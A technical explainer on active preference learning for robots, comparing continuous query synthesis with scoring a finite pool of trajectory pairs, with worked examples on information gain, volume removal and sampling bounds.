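# Continuous Query Generation in Active Preference Learning, and Why a Finite Set of Queries Is Easier to Search

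## What a preference query is and how its value is scored

Active preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what a person wants by choosing options for the person to compare. Roboticists use it for machines such as cars and robot arms, where other ways of learning what people want tend to work badly. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want, for example because an arm with many joints is hard to steer, and also struggle to put a number on how good a given behaviour is. Saying which of two behaviours is better is much easier. But a choice between two options yields at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note in *APReL*, so a system that asks badly chosen questions will need a great many of them.

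Choosing a good query is hard because the options usually form a continuum. A car can take a bend in infinitely many slightly different ways, so there are infinitely many pairs of drives that its owner could compare. A system can search this whole continuum for the most useful pair, or it can draw up a finite list of pairs, score each one and show the owner the best. Many published systems use a list, so they can't present any pair that is not on it.

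### From two drives to one vector

In a preference query, a system asks a person which of two or more options they prefer. For example, a system that is learning a car owner's driving style might show the owner two short simulated drives, A and B, which begin from the same position in the same traffic, and ask which one they prefer. Queries usually offer two options, which is also the case with the simplest mathematics.

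Each drive is a trajectory, written ξ, which is a sequence of states (the car's position, speed and heading) and actions (steering and acceleration) over a fixed period. The system first reduces each trajectory to a few features, φ(ξ). *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses a driving simulator in which the features cover the distance to the nearest lane, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to the other vehicle.

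A reward function then gives each trajectory a single number, higher for drives the owner likes better. The standard choice is a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

Learning the driving style means learning the vector w, which has one weight per feature. An owner in a hurry has a large weight on speed, and a nervous one has a large weight on distance to other cars.

This is a strong assumption because somebody has to pick the features in advance. If the owner mostly minds abrupt braking and no feature measures it, no value of w will describe that owner properly. Researchers keep the assumption because it makes the later steps tractable, and it is still in regular use. *CRED* (2026), which chooses a query's environment as well as its trajectories, has the same linear reward.

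With a linear reward, the owner's choice between A and B depends only on the difference between their features,

ψ = φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B)

because R(ξ_A) − R(ξ_B) = w·ψ. If w·ψ is positive the owner likes A better, and if it is negative, B. Two pairs of drives that look nothing alike but have the same ψ are the same question as far as the model is concerned. It would be convenient to pick the ideal ψ directly, but ψ has to come from two drives that the car can physically make, and as Biyik and colleagues warn, there may be no pair of trajectories behind a given ψ.

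### How answers become a belief

People are not perfectly consistent, least of all when the two drives are nearly equally good. The answer model allows for this. Write I = +1 if the owner picks A and I = −1 if the owner picks B. Then

p(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ψ))

This is the logistic function, which for two options is the same as the softmax or Bradley-Terry model that many papers name instead. The owner picks A 50% of the time when w·ψ = 0, about 73% when w·ψ = 1, and about 95% when w·ψ = 3.

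The length of w therefore matters here, although it would not for a perfectly consistent person. Doubling w leaves the order of preference unchanged but makes the simulated owner choose the preferred option more often. Researchers commonly restrict w to length 1 or less, and the scale of the features then determines how noisy the model expects answers to be. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) mention a separate temperature parameter for the noise, which the system can also learn. They also add a third possible answer, "About Equal", whose probability depends on the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive.

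The logistic formula doesn't account for what the person was looking at. Someone who compares two drives may notice the speed and miss the heading entirely, and the standard model will then wrongly treat the answer as evidence about both. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this by adding a number for each feature in each query that controls how much the feature influences the answer. If the number is zero, the feature drops out of the formula. The system has to set these numbers before it asks, so the method replaces one assumption about what the person notices with another. This seems like an improvement if the system can steer the person's attention, but risky otherwise.

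Given an answer model, learning is a matter of Bayes' rule. The system holds a belief p(w), a probability distribution over weight vectors, which might start out even over all vectors of length 1 or less. After each answer it multiplies the belief at every w by the probability which that w gave to the answer:

p(w | I) ∝ p(I | w) p(w)

An answer raises the probability of the weight vectors that predicted it and lowers the probability of those that predicted the opposite. No vector's probability drops to zero, because any answer might have been a mistake.

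After a few answers, the belief has an irregular shape that no simple formula describes, so the system represents it by samples, which are weight vectors w₁, …, w_M drawn more densely where the belief is high. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) draws 1,000 of them with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability and requires only the relative height of the belief at different points. To speed up the walk, the paper replaces the logistic formula with min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), which has a similar shape and whose maximum is always 1. From here on, E denotes an average over the belief, computed in practice as a plain average over the samples.

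### Two scores for a query

Before it knows the answer to a query, a system must score how useful that query is likely to be. The literature calls this score an acquisition function, though "query score" is plainer. Two query scores matter most for the robotics work.

Volume removal starts from the belief before anyone rescales it. The total belief is 1. Multiply it by p(I | w), as Bayes' rule requires, but skip the step that makes the result add up to 1 again. What is left is smaller than 1, and the missing part, E[1 − p(I | w)], is the volume that the answer removed. The owner might give either answer, so Bıyık and Sadigh score a query by the answer that removes less:

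volume removal = min{ E[1 − p(I | w)], E[1 − p(−I | w)] }

The probabilities of the two answers sum to 1, so the average of 1 − p(+1 | w) is the probability that the owner will pick B. Volume removal is therefore the predicted probability of the less likely answer. Its maximum is 0.5, reached when the system predicts that both answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues use a version that averages over the two answers instead of taking the minimum, but with two options it ranks queries in the same order.

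Information gain measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a certainty. The information gain of a query is the entropy of the answer, minus the entropy that would remain on average if one already knew w:

information gain = H(I) − E[H(I | w)]

The subtraction removes the uncertainty that comes from the person answering inconsistently. A query scores high only if the system cannot predict the answer but each plausible weight vector w gives one answer a high probability. This can only happen if different weight vectors predict different answers.

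This quantity is the mutual information between the answer and w, which also equals the expected drop in the entropy of the belief, H(w) − E[H(w | I)]. The second form describes learning more naturally, but Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) explain in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that it is much harder to compute. It requires a new posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer, and the entropy of each posterior, which is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. The form that uses the answer's entropy requires only one set of samples for all candidates. For each query, the system computes p(+1 | w) at every sample, takes h of the average, and subtracts the average of h. Bıyık and colleagues find that this takes the same order of computation as volume removal.

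A small example shows how the scores behave. Suppose the car has two features, speed and distance to other cars, in suitable units. The belief assigns probability one half to the weight vector (1,0), which describes an owner who cares only about speed, and one half to (0,1), which describes an owner who cares only about distance.

Suppose drive A has features (5,5) and drive B has (2,2), so that ψ = (3,3) and A is better on both features. For either owner, w·ψ = 3, so the probability of picking A is 0.95. The answer has an entropy of about 0.28 bits, but all of it comes from noise in the owner's choice and remains once w is known, so the information gain is exactly 0.

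If the drives are instead (5,2) and (2,5), then ψ = (3,−3). The speed lover picks A with probability 0.95 and the distance lover with probability 0.05. Averaged over the belief, the two answers are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. If we knew which owner was answering, the entropy would still be 0.28 bits, so the gain is about 0.72 bits. The other formula gives the same gain. The belief starts with an entropy of 1 bit, and either answer shifts it to 0.95 against 0.05, which leaves 0.28 bits.

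| ψ | p(A) if w = (1,0) | p(A) if w = (0,1) | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 bits |
| (3,−3) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |
| (1,−1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |

Both scores put (3,−3) far above (3,3). They part company over (1,−1), where the drives differ in the same direction but less. The forecast is still an even split, so volume removal stays at its maximum. Information gain falls by more than three quarters, because each owner now finds the question hard and often gives the "wrong" answer. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that knows only that its user wants some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. Cutting the range in half means asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, and nobody can tell. (Taken to the limit, two identical drives also get the full 0.5, although a choice between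 them reveals nothing about the owner.)

A query's score depends on the system's current belief. If the system asks (3,−3) and the person answers "A", asking the same query again has an information gain of only about 0.16 bits, because the belief already leans heavily towards the speed lover. The system therefore has to repeat its search after every answer, usually while the person waits. The usual methods look only one question ahead and choose the query that scores best now, because planning the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard and, in practice, infeasible for all but tiny problems.

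### Making a query or picking one

The formulas above can score any query, but they don't specify where the queries come from. Active learning has two main approaches to obtaining them, and *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes both for machine learning in general.

In query synthesis, the system constructs the query from scratch. For the car, it treats the starting state and both sequences of controls as variables and adjusts them to make the score as high as possible. In pool-based selection, the system starts with a finite pool, scores the candidate queries and picks the one with the highest score. The pool may hold ready-made pairs or single trajectories that the system pairs up; a thousand drives make 499,500 pairs. Its members can come from recorded data or a random generator, and the pool usually stays the same from one question to the next.

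Synthesised queries can be hard for people to answer. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had people label handwritten characters synthesised by a learning algorithm. Many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrids of real ones. A synthesised drive obeys the physics of the car, but neither score prevents it from being one that no owner would ever see on the road. A pool, by contrast, contains only the drives that a person or a generator put there.

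*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) applies both approaches to the same task, model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead by optimisation. Its pool-based method picks pairs from a fixed dataset, using a score that combines uncertainty and trajectory diversity. Its synthesis method generates new pairs during learning, using the controller learned so far. In numerical tests, both methods could beat random choice and came closer to the performance achieved with a larger set of human answers. This is decent evidence that both approaches are workable, but it offers little evidence about which is better elsewhere.

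### Which space is continuous

In this literature, "continuous" can describe the trajectories a query asks about or the space of possible reward functions to learn, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Sadigh and colleagues work with both continuous trajectories and a continuous space of reward functions.

The space of reward functions is continuous because each weight in w can take any value in a range. Sampling replaces an integral over all w with a sum over a thousand or so vectors, whether the query comes from an optimiser or a list. When the reward function is a neural network, the space is enormous and good samples are hard to get. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) addresses this problem so that a system can compute information gain for neural reward models by sampling. Better samples make the score for a given pair of trajectories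 more accurate, but the system still has to choose which of the infinitely many pairs to score.

The space of queries is continuous because the controls take real values. If each drive lasts five time steps, with one steering value and one acceleration value per step, describing a pair of drives takes twenty real numbers, plus those that fix the starting state. "Continuous query generation" means searching over these numbers.

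Either the weight space or the query space can be continuous while the other is finite. In the worked example, the belief held only two weight vectors, but ψ could have been any point in the plane that the car's dynamics allow. In Bıyık and Sadigh's batch method, w ranges over a continuous ball, but the queries come from a finite set of sampled pairs. When a robotics paper reports that it "discretised" the problem, usually only the set of queries is finite, and the reward function can still be any of infinitely many.

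## Why a finite list of queries is easier to search

The simplest way to find the best query on a finite list is to score every entry. Bıyık and colleagues describe this search over a fixed set of trajectories as widely used, and it is the method their software library provides. Searching the whole continuum means adjusting steering and acceleration until no small adjustment improves the query, which is slower and can end at a mediocre query. The loss from using a list depends mainly on how many dimensions the list has to cover.

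### Scoring every pair

For example, a simulator might produce 1,000 drives, all from the same starting position in the same traffic, and the system might reduce each one to four features. The drives make 499,500 pairs, or roughly 500,000 queries, and computing ψ for each takes four subtractions. If 1,000 sampled weight vectors represent the belief, scoring the whole list takes about 500,000 × 1,000 = 5×10⁸ inner products w·ψ. Each inner product takes four multiplications and three additions, so the total is about 3.5 billion elementary operations, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. Computing the logistic function and the entropies adds some more.

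The simulator ran only 1,000 times, all before the first question. The scores change after every answer, but the drives and their features don't. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore sampled 500,000 pairs, computed the ψ vectors once, and used the same set for every round of every experiment.

Enumeration also requires only the value of the score at each entry, so it works even if the score has jumps or corners. It can't get stuck at a local optimum, because it checks every entry. (The winner is the best entry according to the sampled belief, which is an approximation, but synthesis has the same problem.) No entry's score depends on another's, so the work can be divided among a hundred processors that each score 5,000 queries and report their best.

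Finally, every ψ on the list comes from two drives the simulated car has made. This is the main reason Biyik and colleagues, after grouping similar queries into clusters, pick the most central existing query from a cluster instead of its average ψ. An engineer can also inspect a list beforehand and delete any dangerous queries, whereas an optimiser might select any controls within its limits.

### Climbing a continuous score

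To synthesise a query, the system starts from a pair of control sequences, often a random one. It simulates both drives, computes their features, and scores the pair. It then computes the gradient, which is the direction in the space of controls in which the score rises fastest, takes a step in that direction, and simulates again. The quasi-Newton methods that Bıyık and Sadigh mention also estimate how the gradient is changing, to choose better steps. The search stops when no small change raises the score, but the result may be only a local optimum, with a better pair elsewhere.

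Whatever the dynamics, information gain can't form a single smooth dome, where the climb would always reach the top. Swapping A and B in the best pair of drives gives the owner the same choice and so the same score, but the swapped pair is a different point in the space of controls. Halfway between the two points, both drives have the same controls, the average of A's and B's, so ψ = 0 and the information gain is zero. The score therefore has a valley between two equally high peaks. Either peak will do, but having two rules out the convex methods that guarantee finding the global optimum.

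The peaks that do cause problems come from the dynamics and the features. A car can pass a slower one on the left or the right, but a path halfway between the two causes a collision. In one of the simulated tasks used by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot tosses an object towards two baskets, and one feature is the distance to the closest basket. As the landing point moves from one basket to the other, this distance rises and then falls, with a sharp corner where the closest basket changes. The gradient doesn't exist at the corner, and it points to a different basket on each side. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that non-convexity explains why synthesis did poorly on this task and on a simulated Moon landing.

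Each step can also require a lot of computation. Suppose the starting state is fixed and a pair of drives has twenty control values, as in the five-step example earlier. If the simulator doesn't supply derivatives, the system can estimate the gradient by nudging each control in turn. This takes 22 simulated drives, two for the current pair and one for each nudge. A climb of 100 steps from each of ten starting points then takes 22,000 simulations to choose one question. These numbers are again illustrative. A simulator that computes its own derivatives would need far fewer simulations, but the system would still have to run them as it searches.

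Longer drives make continuous queries harder to search because they add dimensions to the search space. It has 2 × (T × dim u) + dim x⁰ dimensions, where T is the number of time steps, dim u the number of controls per step, and dim x⁰ the number of values that fix the starting state. Going from five steps to a hundred raises the number of control values from 20 to 400. Biyik and colleagues shortened their simulated tasks to keep synthesis tractable, and note that they wouldn't have needed to with a stored set of queries. A hundred-step drive takes longer to simulate, but its entry in a finite list still has four features.

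Gradients are still useful. Where the score is smooth, a gradient shows how to adjust twenty controls at once to improve it, whereas a random list would contain the improved pair only by luck. A system could also score a list first and then use gradients to improve the best few entries, if it can run the extra simulations.

### How good is the best of K random queries?

Suppose the list consists of K queries drawn independently at random. Call a query good if it belongs to the top fraction q of everything the generator might produce. One draw misses the good queries with probability 1 − q, and all K draws miss them with probability (1 − q)^K. The best query on the list is therefore good with probability

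1 − (1 − q)^K

To have a 99% chance of including a query from the top 1%, K must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2, so 459 queries are enough. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008), a paper on control system design, proves that this number is both necessary and sufficient when the score varies continuously enough for an exact top 1% to exist. A list of 500,000 independent queries has over a 99% chance of including one from the top 0.001%.

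The formula assumes independent draws. The 499,500 pairs from 1,000 drives are not independent, because each drive appears in 999 of them, but they include 500 pairs that share no drive. The probability that at least one of those 500 is in the top 1% is more than 99%, and considering the remaining pairs cannot lower it.

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this calculation, so a car with two controls and a car with two thousand both need 459 queries. However, the calculation concerns only the rank of the solution found, not how far its value lies from the best. *SNEAK* (2021), which uses the same formula to explain the performance of a search method for software engineering, lists this among its optimistic assumptions.

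A guarantee about the score itself requires replacing q with the fraction of the space's volume in which the score is within some tolerance of the maximum. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) gives the formula in this form. The fraction is usually unknown and can be tiny.

As a toy example, suppose the queries fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and each query's score is 1 minus its distance from the centre. The top 1% of queries then fill a smaller ball around the same centre, whose radius r satisfies r^d = 0.01. In two dimensions r is 0.1, so every query in the top 1% scores at least 0.9. In twenty dimensions r is 0.79, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, and a query in the top 1% may score as little as 0.21.

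| Dimensions | Score reached with 99% probability, K = 459 | Same, K = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The best query in the long list comes close to the maximum in four dimensions. In twenty dimensions it reaches less than half the maximum, even though it outranks more than 99.999% of the alternatives.

Scores with a rounded top are easier to search, since a query slightly away from the peak scores only slightly lower. For functions in d dimensions that meet a regularity condition, *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves that the expected gap between the best of λ random points and the true optimum shrinks at least as fast as λ^(−2/d), up to a constant. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, halving the gap takes four times as many points in four dimensions and 1,024 times as many in twenty.

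### A bound from coverage

The system can also bound its loss without any probabilities, if the score doesn't change too abruptly. A score s is L-Lipschitz if

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

for any two queries x and y, so that moving a distance of 1 changes the score by at most L. Suppose the list covers the space to within ε, meaning that every possible query has a list entry no further than ε away. The best possible query, x\*, then has such a neighbour x on the list, and s(x) ≥ s(x\*) − Lε. The best entry on the list scores at least as high as x, so choosing from the list costs at most Lε.

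A finite list can still be too long to search. In a unit cube, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about ten points along each axis and therefore about 10^d points in total. That is 10,000 points in four dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty, which a machine scoring a billion queries a second would take about 3,000 years to search. Even then, the twenty-dimensional grid is coarse. If its points lie in the middle of their cells, the corner of a cell is 0.05√d from the nearest point, which is 0.1 in four dimensions and 0.22 in twenty.

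Random lists have the same problem. For a cube with sides of length 2, *Global optimization using random embeddings* (2021) gives a formula for the chance that one uniform sample lands within a given distance of the optimum, if the optimum is not too near the edge. For a distance of 0.1 in four dimensions, the chance is about 1 in 32,000, so roughly 150,000 samples are needed for a 99% chance of getting one that close. In twenty dimensions, the chance for a single sample is about 2.5×10⁻²⁸.

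Such bounds are pessimistic because they allow for the worst function with the given L. Performance on ordinary functions can be much better, as *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition* (Kim, Liu and Chen, 2025) found for a related problem. Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of an unknown function by repeatedly fitting a statistical model to it and evaluating the function at the point with the highest acquisition score. The paper compares three standard optimisers for finding that point with the simplest alternative, scoring random points and taking the best. On six test functions with two to six dimensions, over 20 runs each, random sampling was competitive with the optimisers and sometimes better. It also had one of the lowest average running times, though its advantage narrowed as the dimension grew.

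The theory in the same paper is less encouraging for high dimensions. If the system draws t fresh random points in round t, the proven bound on the total shortfall after T rounds has an extra term of order T^((d−1)/d), ignoring logarithms. Averaged per round, this term is of order T^(−1/d). After 1,000 rounds, the average has fallen by a factor of about 32 in two dimensions but only 1.4 in twenty, and people won't answer 1,000 questions about their car. Kim and colleagues also draw new points in every round, whereas a system with a fixed pool never fills the gaps in it.

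### Few features, many controls

With a linear reward, the score depends on the controls only through ψ, so the list only has to come close to every feasible ψ. In the example, ψ has four dimensions, however many controls there are. The list can leave most of the space of controls empty, so the calculations above for covering twenty dimensions don't apply.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012) noticed something similar when tuning the settings of machine-learning systems. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, they conclude that random search did surprisingly well over large numbers of settings because most of the settings hardly matter, so it was really searching fewer dimensions than it appeared to. The driving case is a little different because every control may matter, but four numbers capture what matters about them.

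L is also known when the score is treated as a function of ψ. With the logistic answer model and weight vectors of length 1 or less, differentiating the formula for information gain shows that its slope is at most about 0.65 bits per unit of ψ. There is no such general bound for the controls, because the slope there also depends on how strongly the features change with them. If a slight turn of the wheel decides whether the car hits a kerb, the features may jump, in which case L isn't finite.

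A pool that covers the feasible drives also covers the feasible pairs. If every feasible drive has features within δ of those of some drive in the pool, then by the triangle inequality every feasible ψ is within 2δ of the ψ of some pair in the pool. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the pool contains drives at all 10,000 points of the four-dimensional grid. Then δ is 0.1, and the best pair in the pool falls short of the best possible query by at most 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 bits. This worst-case loss is not negligible, since no question on this scale can yield more than about 0.47 bits. The 10,000 drives also make almost 50 million pairs. The computation needed for simulation grows in proportion to the number of drives, and the computation needed for scoring grows with its square, so a system with a large pool will probably score only some of the pairs.

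All this assumes that the pool covers feature space, and drawing the controls at random doesn't ensure that. Suppose one feature is the average acceleration over a drive, and the generator picks each step's acceleration independently and uniformly between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). In a drive of five steps, the average exceeds 0.5 about 2.5% of the time. In a drive of a hundred steps, the random values cancel out, and the probability is less than 1 in 10¹⁷. A list of 500,000 such drives would almost certainly contain none in which the car accelerates steadily at half throttle, although any driver could do it. The best-of-K formula doesn't help, because its "top 1%" means the top 1% of what this generator produces.

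Bıyık and Sadigh had to construct an artificial system to get even coverage. To compare their methods independently of any particular dynamics, they made the features equal to the controls, so uniform controls gave uniform features, which does not happen in ordinary simulators.

Biyik and colleagues correctly point out that the list doesn't need any good drives, because a system can learn the true reward function by comparing bad ones, as long as the queries cover the feature space well. This makes pools much easier to build. But if all the drives have nearly the same features, every ψ is short, the owner's answers are close to random, and the system learns slowly. The obvious remedy is a better generator, such as one that holds each acceleration for many steps. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) say that existing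 methods often struggle to explore the full space of trajectories, particularly in long tasks, which fits the arithmetic above.

A pool can also be missing whole scenes. If the simulator generates every drive on an empty road, no two drives differ in their distance to other cars, so no question on the list can reveal how much the owner cares about that distance. Adding more drives on the same road would not help. *CRED*, the later version of the work by Tung and colleagues, makes the general point that how informative a query is depends on the environment as well as the trajectories.

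If the reward function is a neural network that takes in the whole trajectory, there is no short ψ to reduce the number of dimensions, and two drives with the same speed and lane position may have different rewards. A finite list is as easy to score as before, apart from the computation needed to run the network, but the argument that a few thousand drives cover everything that matters no longer applies.

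### When the list is the slow part

Continuous search is hard here because the score depends on the controls only through the simulator and the features. It can be easier than searching a finite list if the system can choose the features directly and the belief has a convenient shape. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) study such a case in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*. They represent a person as a point in a d-dimensional space of items, where the person prefers whichever of two items is nearer, and they approximate the belief about that point with a Gaussian.

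The search then almost reduces to a formula. The two items should lie on opposite sides of the belief's mean, at equal distances from it, so that both answers are equally likely. The line between them should follow the direction where the belief is most uncertain. A one-dimensional search can then find the best distance between the items. Items too close together are hard to tell apart, and in the paper's answer model very dissimilar items also produce unreliable answers, so the best distance is somewhere in between.

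With S samples of the belief, this takes on the order of S·d² operations, whereas scoring P pairs takes P·S·d. Ignoring constant factors, scoring the pairs takes P/d times as many operations, or about 125,000 times as many for 500,000 pairs in four dimensions. In simulated tuning of a wheeled robot's controller, the synthesised queries gave the lowest tracking error in every experiment, although the pool-based method sometimes came close.

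The formula is less useful when the person can only compare existing items, because replacing each ideal item with its nearest neighbour can produce a pair that points in quite a different direction. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore use the ideal pair as a filter. They rank the available pairs by a quick-to-compute measure of how far they depart from it, then compute the full score for only the most promising fraction. This is faster than scoring every pair, but the system still has to go through a list, which is a serious problem when the list is too long to enumerate.

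The shortcut doesn't work for the car, since there may be no pair of drives behind the ideal ψ.

### Sequences of questions

A list makes it easy to find the best next question, but planning a whole sequence remains hard. Suppose a system plans three questions ahead using a list of K = 500,000 questions, each with two possible answers. The first two questions and their answers can form 2K × 2K = 4K² histories, and the system must score K third questions for each one. This comes to 4K³, or 5×10¹⁷ scores, compared with 5×10⁵ for a single question.

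Choosing several queries at once, before the owner answers any, is no easier. Biyik and colleagues cut their list to the 200 queries with the highest individual scores and wanted the best set of ten. There are about 2.25×10¹⁶ such sets, and the ten queries with the highest individual scores are a poor choice because they tend to be near-copies of one another.

Some theory supports the approximations that systems use instead. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that two of their batch methods remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if they can ask b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size and ε is a fraction of the volume, not a distance. With batches of ten and ε = 0.01, that means about 46 times as many questions, so the guarantee is weak in practice. The proof also ignores the error from sampling the space of queries by assuming that the list contains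 a query as good as the best one in the continuum.

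## Driving trajectories synthesised by gradient search

Before 2017, active preference-learning systems typically picked each question from a discrete or sampled set. Sadigh and colleagues built a system that constructs its questions by continuous optimisation, for a simulated car much like the one in the examples above. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in full. Each question consists of two whole trajectories, and Sadigh chose continuous optimisation because a discrete set seemed likely to work badly in such a large space. In simulation, the system learned faster than a version that searched a list. Two years later, however, a group that included Sadigh showed that volume removal, the score the system maximises when choosing a question, can be highest for a question whose answer gives the system no information.

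### What the optimiser adjusts

In each question, the owner compares two drives in the same scenario, which consists of a starting state x⁰ and the other car's actions u_R. The optimiser chooses x⁰, u_R, and the two control sequences for the owner's car, u_A and u_B.

The two drives share a scenario, so any difference between their features comes from the owner's car alone. Letting the optimiser choose the scenario also widens the range of questions. Sadigh's example is a moral dilemma in which the driver must choose between two undesirable outcomes. An optimiser can create such situations, which are rare in recorded driving.

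The simulated drives last five time steps. Each of the three control sequences specifies steering and acceleration at every step, which makes 30 numbers in total. If each car's state consists of a position, a heading and a speed, the starting state adds another eight, so the optimiser searches a 38-dimensional space.

Written in terms of the feature difference ψ, the problem is to maximise

min{ E[1 − f_ψ(w)], E[1 − f_−ψ(w)] }, subject to ψ ∈ F

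The update multiplies the belief at w by f_ψ(w) after the answer "A" and by f_−ψ(w) after "B". F is the set of feature differences that two physically possible drives in the same scenario can produce.

F has no convenient formula, so the system searches over x⁰, u_R, u_A and u_B and computes ψ from the two drives that the car's equations of motion produce. Every ψ it considers is therefore in F, but the score is a complicated, non-convex function of the 38 numbers.

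To climb this function, the system must compute how a small turn of the wheel at, say, step two would change the score. The turn changes the car's later positions and headings, these change the features, the features change ψ, and ψ changes the score. Each link has a derivative, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to all 38 numbers.

A quasi-Newton method then chooses the steps. It estimates the curvature from gradients it has already computed, so it doesn't need the 741 different second derivatives that a function of 38 variables has. (The minimum in the score is a nuisance here. It puts a crease in the function wherever the two averages are equal, which is often where the best questions are, and quasi-Newton methods work best on smooth functions.)

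### Sampling the belief

The system estimates the averages in the score from sampled weight vectors. Sadigh notes that efficient algorithms exist for computing the volume itself, but she uses samples because they turn the score into a plain sum that the system can differentiate with respect to the query.

Sampling is fairly easy here because the belief over w is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function, so it can't have separate peaks. The belief starts as a uniform distribution over vectors of length 1 or less, which is log-concave, and every answer multiplies it by a logistic factor, which is log-concave too. Products of log-concave functions are log-concave, so the belief stays log-concave however many questions the owner answers. The search over w therefore never faces the multiple peaks that make the search over queries hard.

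The adaptive Metropolis algorithm, the random walk that draws the samples, works best when it starts at the belief's highest point. With the logistic formula, finding that point means solving a convex optimisation problem after every answer. Sadigh avoids this by using the factor f_ψ(w) = min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), which Bıyık and Sadigh's batch method also uses.

If w predicted the owner's answer, the factor is 1 and the belief at w stays as it was. If w predicted the opposite, the factor is exp(−|w·ψ|). For |w·ψ| = 3 the two factors are 1 and 0.05, whereas the logistic formula gives 0.95 and 0.05. No factor is ever greater than 1, and at w = 0 every factor equals 1, so the walk can always begin at zero. (The printed pseudocode has I outside the exponential, which would make the belief negative after an answer of "B". This must be a misprint.)

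This factor simplifies computation but does not model how people answer. For a given w, the factors for "A" and "B" add up to 1 + exp(−|w·ψ|), which is more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities of two alternatives. The belief also always peaks at w = 0, the weight vector of an owner who cares about nothing. This probably does less harm than one might expect, because the drives have five features and only about 3% of a five-dimensional ball's volume lies within half the radius of the centre, so most samples still come from elsewhere. The ranking of drives also depends only on the direction of w.

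### A guarantee about volume

Like most such systems, this one chooses each question without planning later ones. Sadigh proves that this greedy approach removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions.

The proof depends on diminishing returns. At any w, an answer removes a fraction 1 − f_ψ(w) of the current unnormalised belief. Earlier answers can only have lowered that belief, so the same answer to the same question never removes more volume if it comes later. This property is called submodularity, and adaptive submodularity extends it to questions that depend on earlier answers. By a known theorem for such quantities, l greedy questions achieve on average at least 1 − exp(−l/k) of what the best strategy achieves with k. Setting l = k·ln(1/ε) gives the result.

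If the best strategy uses ten questions, ten greedy questions are guaranteed to remove at least 63% as much volume on average, and 46 greedy questions at least 99% as much. The guarantee for the batch methods mentioned earlier is much weaker, because it also multiplies the number of questions by the batch size.

The theorem assumes that every search finds the best feasible question and that the samples represent the belief exactly. Gradient search on a non-convex function can't guarantee the first, and Sadigh writes that one can't make strict claims about convergence in general. Even a perfect search might make little progress, because F might contain no useful questions, and then the best strategy would do badly too. The theorem also assumes the exact logistic factor, while the algorithm uses min(1, exp(I w·ψ)).

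A system that scores every query on a finite list satisfies the assumption about the search, but the guarantee is then only relative to the best strategy restricted to that list.

### Comparison with a list

To test the method, Sadigh simulated an owner with known weights. The five features measured how close the car was to the edges of the road, how well it stayed in its lane, how far its speed was from the limit, how well its heading matched the road, and how close it came to the other car. The simulated owner compared drives using the true reward function, and the measure of success was

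m = E[ w·w_true / (‖w‖ ‖w_true‖) ]

This measure is the cosine of the angle between w and the true weights, averaged over the belief. It starts at 0, since the initial belief is the same in all directions, and would reach 1 if the belief were concentrated entirely in the direction of the true weights. It doesn't measure how the car would drive with the learned weights, and a small error in the collision weight can matter a lot. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) makes the general point that errors in a learned reward function can have highly undesirable consequences.

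One of the two alternatives, a "non-active" method, picked a scenario uniformly at random, drew two weight vectors from the current belief, and computed the best drive for each. The owner then compared the two drives. This method makes some use of earlier answers, because they shape the belief it draws from, but it doesn't look for the most informative pair. Sadigh chose it because entirely random drives would have been too easy to beat.

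The other alternative, the "non-synthesis" method, scored a sampled set of queries and asked the best one.

In paired t-tests, synthesis beat both the non-active method (t(1999) = 122.4) and the discrete set (t(1999) = 35.4), with p < 0.0001 for each. Dividing each t value by the square root of 2,000, the number of pairs, gives an average advantage of about 2.7 standard deviations of the paired differences over the non-active method and about 0.8 over the discrete set. On this measure, choosing questions for their information mattered more than three times as much as synthesising them. The p-values need some caution because they assume independent pairs. Sadigh shows the belief after 200 questions, and ten runs of that length would make 2,000 measurements. If the pairs came from successive questions in the same runs, they were far from independent.

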